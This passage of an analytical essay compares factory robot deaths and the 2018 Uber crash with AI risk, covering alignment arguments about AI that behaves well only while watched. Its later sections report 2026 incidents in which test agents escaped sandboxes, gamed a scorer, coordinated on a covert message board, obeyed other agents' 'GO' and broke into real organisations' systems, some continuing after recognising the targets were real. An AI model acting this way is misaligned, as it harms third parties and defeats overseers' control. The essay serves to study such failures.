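|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

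Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The larger third study did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from that study's unadjusted figures gives a 95 percent range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so any loss of concern was probably small. Its participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

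The first study even found a small rise in concern about immediate harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites the research as support for the general claim in its title. The later, weaker results do not establish that much. Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones.

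The experiments measured opinions just after people had read five headlines. Years of coverage could have a different effect, and a government can neglect a problem that voters still care about. Hoes and Gilardi also tested whether one subject crowds out another, whereas coverage of robot deaths has often obscured a cause within a single story. A reader of "Robot kills man" may remain as worried as ever about workplace safety and still not learn that there was a gap in the fence. Osborne's complaint about Baunatal concerns this kind of omission, so the experiments don't refute it.

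Talk of extinction may also be ineffective. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it has not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and conclude that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

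### Catastrophes that allow no second attempt

One objection is that the comparison reassures too much. The die-cast accident killed only the operator, so NIOSH could investigate it and the company could close the gaps around its robot.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom classifies dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A factory death is personal and terminal because it directly affects only the victim, who cannot recover. A world war with conventional weapons would be global but endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal. Its outcome would either destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

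The die-cast operator was killed, but his employer learned from the pinch point behind the robot. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. Bostrom therefore calls the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience, "unworkable" for existential risks. His definition of existential risk also covers disasters whose survivors can never recover. They might understand exactly what had gone wrong but be unable to use that knowledge.

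Bostrom thinks this affects institutions as well as engineers. People developed their habits and rules for managing danger through long experience of car accidents, epidemics and disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal. Nobody has experienced an existential disaster, so both public fear and existing policy may be badly matched to it. Prevention is also a global public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they pay for it, so companies and countries are likely to invest too little.

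His first example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but if it had been possible, nobody could have revised the design after the explosion. The case shows that an alarming possibility can be unfounded and still need to be ruled out by theory rather than by trial and error.

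Bostrom allows one exception in a footnote. Small meteors have hit the Earth, and their record helps scientists estimate the chance of an impact large enough to destroy humanity. He adds that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

Critics question how much this category should count. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies replies that a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everybody. Survivors of such a disaster could learn from it, but this does not weaken Bostrom's point that the total disaster could be worth preventing even if it were much less likely. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that his definition is so strict that planet-wide suffering falls into a lesser class. This dispute is mainly about moral priorities.

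### Yudkowsky and Soares on the first critical attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument about AI alignment in particular, the work of giving an AI system the goals its developers intend. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide the development of AI into two periods. "Before" lasts while AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. "After" begins once a superintelligence could do so if it preferred to. Developers can run safe tests only in the first period, but what they learn has to hold in the second.

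Ordinary engineers also have to extrapolate from tests. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is harder with AI because the system's own options change between testing and real use. They compare it to letting a colleague called Bob play dictator of his town to test whether he would make a good dictator. Bob may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. His good conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with command of an army.

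Developers could try to fool an AI into believing it could seize power, and then train it to behave well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on systems weak enough to be fooled, and that a fake weapon offered to a system differs from one the system has built and understands. Developers could also study the system's internal workings to predict how it would act. That prediction would rest on a theory of how AI minds work and how they change as they grow more capable, and the theory would get its first full test only when the system really could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares think that having several superintelligences police one another has the same problem, because that scheme also has to work the first time.

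A factory that can try again is much more likely to arrive at a safe design. To use invented figures, suppose each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, independent of the others. A single attempt has a 70 percent chance of failure, but the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent. This calculation leaves out the further advantage that engineers usually learn something from each failure.

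Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it is possible to get something right the first time. They mention that engineers sometimes build successful space probes without being able to test them in the conditions that matter. Those engineers have strong theories and robust tools, which Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers lack. Yudkowsky wrote in an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, that he did not consider any of the difficulties he described impossible for human science if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

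Even a strong theory can fail outside the conditions in which people have tested it. Newtonian mechanics made accurate predictions for generations, but it would misdirect a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine a regulator who had to refuse an interstellar mission because of that discrepancy, despite the theory's many successful predictions. They doubt that a real regulator would refuse, and conclude that people should stop advancing AI altogether.

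The example supports caution but is weaker evidence that AI will fail in this way. Many theories carry over to new conditions, and Newton's still works well enough for sending probes to the planets. The dispute is over whether alignment methods will carry over too.

### Gradual deployment and lesser failures

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that no organisation hands a system great power in one step. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down and redesign it. A system has to work well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so one that misread its instructions would fail long before it could do great harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of testing could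 go beyond the last.

This is a persuasive answer to the fear of a powerful and obtuse AI. It is weaker against a system that, like Bob, behaves well because it is being watched. Such a system would pass every minor test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but consider it an engineering problem. They say developers can look inside a model, use other AI systems to help detect deception, and rely on defences outside the model, such as financial controls and secure networks. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the defenders have to know in advance that these measures will work on a system more capable than any they have examined.

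*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, and even that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but argues that gradual effects would not necessarily make AI like past technologies. Gradual progress makes the last safe test similar to the first dangerous situation only if nothing important changes between them. The die-cast operator had gained experience from earlier visits to the robot's work envelope, but only of times when the arm did not catch him.

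Another reply is that lesser failures, such as a weak AI's premature attempt to take over, will teach people what they need to know. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, another LessWrong post, accepts that a system with only a 10 percent chance of success might try, but argues that a system with a 95 percent chance would still be in a new situation, which people would have to handle correctly on the first try.

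Both sides can be correct. Learning from failures in weaker systems could greatly improve the odds of success on the critical attempt without providing a second one. If, in the calculation above, such lessons raised the chance of success from 30 to 90 percent, a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would remain. People who regard learning from small failures as a full answer have to believe that it could reduce the danger much further than that.

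Some critics accept the structure of the argument but reject its confidence. A review in Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, calls Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes an AI takeover as plausible but the argument as far too weak to support a probability above 98 percent. The need to succeed on the first critical attempt makes failure more serious, but the likelihood of failure depends on how hard the task is, and people sometimes succeed at easy tasks the first time.

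The company Mechanize makes a more hostile criticism in an essay reproduced in the LessWrong post *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, complaining that no observation could refute the case for doom. Mechanize has an obvious interest here, since by its own account critics say its work will destroy the world, but the complaint has some force. If good behaviour by AI systems never counts as reassurance because the systems are still weak, no evidence that arrives before a catastrophe can refute the argument. Part of the problem is that nobody could safely run the decisive experiment. But researchers can test intermediate claims, such as whether training that works on one generation of models keeps working on the next, more capable one. Repeated success would not prove that the method would work on a superintelligence, but it ought to reduce the fear somewhat.

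### Opposite conclusions from rejecting the analogy

The two objections apply to different inferences from robot deaths. Calo, Osborne, Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt that a death in a factory is a step towards a catastrophe. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to doubt that the fences people built after such deaths are evidence that they could recover from a catastrophe. Someone could consistently share all these doubts and conclude that Williams's death is no reason to worry either more or less about AI catastrophe.

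The two objections lead to very different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a government guarding against superintelligence would end up deciding which models and research people may publish. They favour resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, and want defenders to have wide access to AI. They warn that restrictions depend on a single barrier, which one technical breakthrough could defeat. In their earlier essay, they admit that open models would help if AI is a normal technology but could release an uncontrollable system if it is not. Yudkowsky and Soares think that possibility is a reason to stop work towards superintelligence.

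A few measures make sense on either view, including early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of serious incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. The larger choice depends on whether AI systems that behave well while people can correct them will still behave well when people cannot. The factory robots provide no evidence about this, because they repeated their stored steps whether or not anyone could stop them.

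## Whether small accidents predict large ones

According to US records, robots continued to kill workers after the first deaths, but only one or two a year, even as factories installed many times more machines. The first deaths caused by cars looked no more ominous, yet road traffic now kills more than a million people a year. A single death is little guide to the later toll, which depends on how many machines people use, how dangerous each one is, and whether they fail one at a time or all together.

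### US robot deaths from 1992 to 2017

The count of 41 deaths that Schneier and Ottenheimer cite comes from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne, a NIOSH researcher, used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which government statisticians compile from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its descriptions of each death for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the matching entries and kept those that clearly involved a robot.

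In 32 of the 41 cases, the robot hit or trapped the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. Where the type of maintenance was recorded, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Most of the victims worked in manufacturing for employers with more than 100 staff, and Michigan and Ohio had six deaths each. Williams and Urada had also gone in to deal with a malfunction, so the early deaths were a good guide to how later ones would happen, though a poor guide to how many there would be.

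Forty-one deaths in 26 years is about 1.6 a year. The annual totals in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *5,250 fatal workplace injuries occurred in 2018* (2019) add up to 144,298 deaths at work over the same period, so robots were involved in roughly 1 in 3,500. Robots also account for few of the deaths caused by machinery. Citing a study of 1992 to 2010, LexisNexis (2015) reports about 770 deaths a year from machines of all kinds, nearly 500 times the robot figure.

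Layne believes that he missed some cases. He did not search for terms such as "manipulator", and the census allowed little space for descriptions before 2011. The first half of his period may be especially incomplete, since only 10 of its 19 descriptions gave the type of robot, compared with 20 of 22 in the second half. NIOSH researchers had earlier reported a higher count of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. The two counts probably used different definitions of a robot-related death. Even the higher count is only about 1 in 2,200 work deaths.

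Meanwhile the number of robots grew far more than the number of deaths. The International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025) counted 393,700 robots in American factories in 2024, about 63 times CDC's estimate of 6,200 for 1982. The federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* put the worldwide total at 5 million in 2025. Layne found seven deaths in the six years to 1997, then nine, nine, seven and nine in successive five-year periods.

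The United States had two well-documented robot deaths from 1979 through 1984, among about 6,200 robots. Someone extrapolating from that rate in 1984 would have predicted about 21 deaths a year among the 393,700 robots the country had in 2024. In the most recent five years of Layne's data, deaths averaged 1.8 a year. The country had fewer robots in those years than in 2024, but not few enough to explain the gap.

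Much of the error could come from the small number of early deaths. With two deaths in six years, the 95% confidence interval for the true six-year average is about 0.24 to 7.2. Scaled to the number of robots in 2024, that range becomes under 3 to 76 deaths a year. The forecaster also would not have known which machines to count. The federation's definition of an industrial robot excludes automated storage systems like the one that killed Williams, but Layne calls his death the first robot-related one in the country.

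### Effects on other injuries and deaths

Counting the people killed by robots leaves out any accidents that robots prevent by taking over dangerous work. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, looked for this effect in injury records from American workplaces between 2005 and 2011. They estimated each local labour market's exposure to robots by combining the mix of industries that employed its people in 1990 with the later growth of robots in those industries. Because local conditions might affect both robot adoption and injuries, they also used the spread of robots in nine European countries to isolate the growth that came from better technology.

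An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16 percent of the average. In manufacturing, injuries fell by 28 percent. Places that later gained more robots did not have different injury trends in the late 1990s, which makes it more likely that the robots caused the fall. Gihleb and colleagues suggest that robots moved people out of physically demanding jobs. Their data came mainly from larger employers in hazardous industries, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere.

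The improvement did not clearly extend to the worst injuries. Cases in which the worker needed time off, restricted duties or a transfer fell by 20 percent, but the subset that required time off did not change significantly. Reporting problems may have hidden a change. Taken at face value, the results suggest that robots made factory work less wearing without making serious accidents much rarer.

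Gihleb and colleagues also found that the same increase in robots raised deaths from drug and alcohol abuse by 10.5 percent, though it had no significant effect on suicide. They suspect that pressure on jobs and fear of losing them caused the rise. In Germany, where earlier research had found no disruptive job losses from robots, they found no significant effect on mental health.

The number of robots in the United States rose by about 0.28 of that increase between 2005 and 2011, which implies roughly 3 percent more drug and alcohol deaths. Drug overdoses alone killed more than 40,000 Americans in 2011, so 3 percent would be over 1,000 deaths a year. This is a crude extrapolation, because comparing regions does not reliably give a national total. But even if the true number is only a tenth of that, robots have contributed to many more deaths through the labour market than by hitting people,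 which nobody could have inferred from the accident at Akashi.

### The first car deaths

Mary Ward, an Irish scientist, died on 31 August 1869 when she fell from a steam carriage built by her cousins and one of its wheels ran over her. She is often described as the first person killed by a motor vehicle. Bridget Driscoll died on 17 August 1896, when a petrol car giving demonstration rides struck her in the grounds of the Crystal Palace in London. The inquest jury returned a verdict of accidental death, and the coroner reportedly said he hoped such a thing would never happen again. The World Health Organization estimates that road traffic killed 1.19 million people in 2021.

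Someone who dismissed Driscoll's death as an isolated accident would have been badly wrong. Someone who expected a similar toll from robots after Urada's death would have been wrong too. Both forecasts need the same two quantities:

deaths per year = machines in use × deaths per machine per year

Road accidents killed about 41,000 people in the United States in 2023, or about one for every 7,000 of the country's roughly 280 million registered vehicles. If robots still kill 1.8 American workers a year, that is one death for every 220,000 robots. A vehicle is then about 32 times as deadly as a robot, and there are about 700 times as many vehicles, so the death toll from vehicles is nearly 23,000 times as high.

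Part of the difference comes from where the machines operate. Cars share streets with everybody, while most industrial robots stand behind fences that only a few workers have reason to enter. Driscoll's death in 1896 showed only that a slow car could kill a pedestrian. Nobody knew then how many people would own cars or how fast they would drive.

The death rate and the yearly death toll can also move in opposite directions. American drivers covered about 60 times as many miles in 2023 as in 1921. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from about 24 to about 1.3 over that period, yet the yearly toll roughly tripled because driving grew faster than the risk per mile fell. With robots, the risk seems to have fallen roughly as fast as the number of robots grew.

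People also chose cars as a precedent after seeing how they turned out. Two French balloonists, Jean-François Pilâtre de Rozier and Pierre Romain, died trying to cross the English Channel in 1785, in what is usually called the first fatal air accident, but ballooning never became a leading cause of death. The first accident does not show whether the balloon or the car is the better precedent for AI.

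The number of AI systems in use could grow much faster than the number of robots did. Robot numbers in the United States rose by about 10 percent a year between 1982 and 2024, whereas a company with enough computing power can start thousands more copies of an AI model in minutes. If the risk per copy stayed the same, the harm would grow as quickly as the number of copies, and there would be less time to notice it and make each copy safer.

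### Heinrich's ratio

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, argued in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention* that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers later drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce those at the top in proportion.

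Critics doubt both Heinrich's numbers and his conclusion. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, pointed out that Heinrich's original records were not available, so nobody can check how he classified the cases. The figure of 300 is especially doubtful, because employers seldom recorded accidents that hurt nobody. Heinrich also blamed 88 percent of accidents on unsafe acts by workers, but that judgement depended heavily on what employers chose to report. Manuele argued that many serious injuries have different causes from minor ones, and that managers who concentrate on frequent minor injuries will miss those causes.

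An invented example shows why the ratio can mislead. In one year, a factory has 3,000 trips and stumbles, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. Workers also enter a live robot's work envelope ten times, each with a 1 in 100 chance of death. The trips and stumbles account for 0.03 expected deaths and the entries for 0.1. Halving the trips and stumbles would halve the accident total but reduce expected deaths by only about 12 percent. Gihleb and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since total injuries fell without a clear fall in the most serious ones.

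Heinrich's own wording was narrower than the popular version because he compared accidents of the same kind, and in that form his idea is still useful. In CDC's summary of surveys from Japan and Sweden, the largest share of nonfatal robot injuries occurred while people were programming or repairing the machines. Most of the deaths in Layne's study also occurred during maintenance, so the nonfatal injuries were a good guide to the activity in which most people died. Unauthorised entry, which got much of the blame for the die-cast operator's death, accounted for only 11.2 percent of the injuries in Japan and 5.1 percent in Sweden.

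Minor accidents also give investigators more cases to study. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Patterns are much easier to find in hundreds of cases than in one or two deaths a year.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower while restarting part of the plant. Flammable liquid overflowed from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP then appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine safety at its five American refineries.

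The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP had judged safety largely by its injury rates and had mistaken their improvement for evidence that it was controlling the risk of a major accident. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and strains. A refinery can reduce these with better boots and handrails without repairing the gauges that measure the liquid level in its towers.

Other small accidents had given better warning. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found eight serious incidents involving the same vent system between 1994 and 2004. Several were informative because they followed the same path as the disaster, with flammable vapour gathering near the ground, except that the vapour did not ignite.

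The same distinction applies to AI. A chatbot's offensive or false answers are common and usually limited in effect, like slips and falls. An AI agent that gets out of a test environment without harming anyone is more like a vapour cloud that does not ignite. A company could halve the number of bad answers and learn nothing about how likely its agents are to escape. It would learn more by recording every escape and finding out what kept the harmless ones from becoming serious.

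### Machines that fail together

Even an accurate average can hide the risk of a disaster. Suppose there are 10,000 machines and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person each day. If the failures are independent, meaning that one machine's failure does not make another's more likely, there will be about one death a day, and ten or more deaths in one day would happen about once in 25,000 years.

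Now suppose the same 10,000 machines never fail separately, but each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a common-cause failure, in which a shared fault makes each of them kill one person. The average is still one death a day, but nobody dies for about 27 years on average, and then 10,000 people die on a single day.

Real systems can have both independent failures and a shared fault. In the last row of the table, independent failures account for nine tenths of the average risk and a shared fault accounts for one tenth.

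| Pattern | Average deaths a day | Days with a death | Chance of ten or more deaths on a given day | Chance of ten years without a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 | 63% | 1 in 9 million | practically zero |
| One shared fault | 1 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| Mixture | 1 | 59% | 1 in 100,000 | practically zero |

A few months of records of small accidents would be enough to estimate the total risk if failures are independent. With one shared fault, there are no small accidents, and an inspector who watched the machines for a decade would probably conclude that they were perfectly safe. The mixture is the most misleading case. Deaths occur almost every other day or more often, so the inspector has plenty of data, but can't use it to predict the disaster that comes only about once in 270 years.

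A long period without a disaster is less reassuring than it seems. After ten years with no shared failure, an inspector could be 95 percent confident only that the daily chance of one was below about 1 in 1,200. If each shared failure killed 10,000 people, that would still allow an average of up to about eight deaths a day, eight times the toll from all the independent failures.

Factory robots have mostly followed the first pattern. Robots may share a bad design, but each can only kill somebody within its reach, and workers enter that space at different times in different plants. If a fault set off 10,000 robots at the same moment, and a worker was within reach of 1 in 500 of them, 20 people would be in danger. That would be a terrible accident, but fences and the scattered timing of repairs would protect nearly everyone else.

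Networked software can fail on a much larger scale. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. An engineer who had counted ordinary crashes on individual computers beforehand would have learned very little about the chance of such an outage.

Networked AI probably resembles the mixture, with a larger shared part than factory robots have. Many of its failures depend on what one user asked, so they occur separately. But copies of a model share the same faults, as Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out, and a developer can change the model behind millions of conversations with one update. When agents exchange messages or files, one failure can also cause the next. Central control also helps, because a developer can withdraw a faulty model from its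 own servers at once, whereas someone had to fence each robot separately. That advantage disappears if other people hold copies of the model, or if an agent can act before anyone notices the fault.

Testing this judgement requires data that companies mostly hold. They would need to publish how many copies of each model were running and how many tasks those copies carried out, because incident rates can't be calculated without those figures. Each incident report would also need the model version, the time, what triggered the failure and how many copies it affected. If failures are independent and conditions stay steady, the daily number of failures will have a variance close to its mean. After researchers allow for changes in use, a variance far above the mean would suggest shared faults or failures that spread.

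Such records could still miss a shared fault that nothing has yet triggered. Researchers can look for one by taking an input that made one copy fail and giving it to many others, including models from different companies, in a secure test environment. In the example with independent failures, the next machine's chance of failing stays at 1 in 10,000 after one has failed. If nearly every copy fails on the same input, the fault is shared, and the number of people at risk depends on how many copies could receive that input at the same time.

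## Whether factory robots and AI systems fail in the same way

A factory robot, an automated car and an AI agent can all do harm while carrying out their assigned job. They differ in how much of the job they work out for themselves, so the analogy with robot deaths fits some of their failures much better than others. The robots that killed Urada and the die-cast operator only repeated stored movements. In March 2018, an automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, after its software detected her but failed to predict her path. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computers of real organisations without authorisation.

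The die-casting robot is the simplest case. None of the 27 steps in its program depended on whether a person was present, so an engineer who read the program and measured the floor could have predicted that the arm would press against anyone in its way. A fence works well against such a machine because the danger stays in a known space and the arm does nothing to leave it. The court opinions describe Williams's transfer vehicle in less detail, but nothing in them suggests that it chose its own actions.

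### The Tempe crash

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about ten at night, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's records.

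Unlike the die-casting robot, the car had sensors that could detect a person. They picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The system tracked her until the car hit her, but it kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
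| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted where an object would go partly from where it had been, but it discarded that history whenever it reclassified the object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It therefore never detected that something was moving steadily sideways towards the car's path. It also never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people doing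 this.

Earlier recognition would have made a large difference. By a rough calculation, the car needed 140 feet to stop within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was still about 155 feet away, but the system predicted that the "bicycle" would continue along the next lane.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To prevent violent braking in response to false alarms, Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system did not warn the operator that this delay had begun. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system could not avoid a crash within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Police estimated that the car could slow at 0.92 g on that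 road. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to engage, full braking from the moment the system detected the emergency would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 20.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With the factory braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors in these simulations and had an interest in the result. Uber and Volvo had fixed the conflict between the two systems by the time testing resumed that December.

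Both kinds of automatic braking were unavailable, so safety depended on the operator. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the time while the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, and it rarely checked the videos of its operators, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule in less than a year. Like the die-cast operator, she had plenty of experience of the machine running without incident, having completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

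Much of this resembles the factory accidents. Uber knew that people crossed the road where they were not supposed to, left a protection switched off, and relied on one worker to make up for it. But a car that shares the road can't be fenced off, and the software misread 5.6 seconds of information. Better recognition was part of the remedy here, though in the robot cases it would have been a distraction from the missing guards. In Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

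### The Hugging Face breach

Uber's system made its mistakes on a route that people had mapped for it, but OpenAI's agents found approaches that nobody had planned during a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions by misusing a shared internal service that supplied them with software. They used it as a message board and as a route to the internet. From 11 July they ran their own code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and obtained some private data. They later gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring did not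 raise the alarm until 19 July.

OpenAI names four behaviours of its models that contributed to the attack: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The models had never solved 22 percent of the tasks in the test (198 of 898), and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Most of the trouble therefore seems to have come from agents that could not finish their tasks.

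METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they concluded from a published description of the test that the scorer would reject flags obtained that way. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI had not used that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

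Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined anyway. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. It paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part. That figure does not show how a typical agent would behave, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and METR studied only those that had found and used the board. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, and METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI models it describes as often unreliable. METR's account of the attack's general size and purpose is better supported than its detailed percentages, because it rests on thousands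 of surviving messages.

### Anthropic's tests and later cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, meant that the connection was open. The models came across real systems and treated them as part of the exercise.

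Three different models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In each one it recognised, in the reasoning it wrote out, that the system was real, but it did not stop.
- Mythos 5 wrote that publishing malicious software would be wrong if it was on the real internet. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The software ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company that the model had not targeted.
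- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then realised that the target was real and stopped.

The research model was the newest of the three, so Anthropic sees a possible sign of improvement. It also warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) has since reported more cases, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) reports that agents in training or testing have also accessed Australia's Medicare statistics service and altered another organisation's database. None of these accounts mentions a death.

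### Barriers and who gets past them

The table compares the three kinds of system on the points that matter most for the analogy.

| | Factory robots, 1979–84 | Uber's test car, 2018 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it sense what it might harm? | Usually not | Yes, but it misclassified Herzberg | Yes, and some agents recognised that their targets were real |
| Could it choose means to an end? | No, it followed stored steps | Only its speed and path along a mapped route | Yes, including means that nobody had planned |
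| How far could its effects reach? | As far as the arm or vehicle could move | The road around the car | Any computer it could get into through a network |
| Could copies act together? | No | No, though they shared software | Yes at OpenAI, though Anthropic reports no such cooperation |
| Would a physical barrier have stopped it? | Yes, if it had no gaps and nobody climbed it | Not on an open road | Yes, if it had cut every connection to the outside |

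The barriers in both cases give good grounds for treating robot deaths as precedents. The open connection in Anthropic's tests was much like the 32-inch gap beside the gate at the die-casting plant, since nobody had to break anything to get through. Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped it find the problem sooner, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the open connection supports it. The conclusion is less convincing for the runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised that a target was real and continued. Those runs also differ from the robot deaths, because a robot arm had no such information to act on.

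OpenAI also made management mistakes of a kind that happen in factories. It ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later restored the usual instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test fell by a factor of more than 100. In late May, one team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. This fits what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy better than normalization of deviance, because the people who restarted the tests did not understand the danger and so had not come to accept it.

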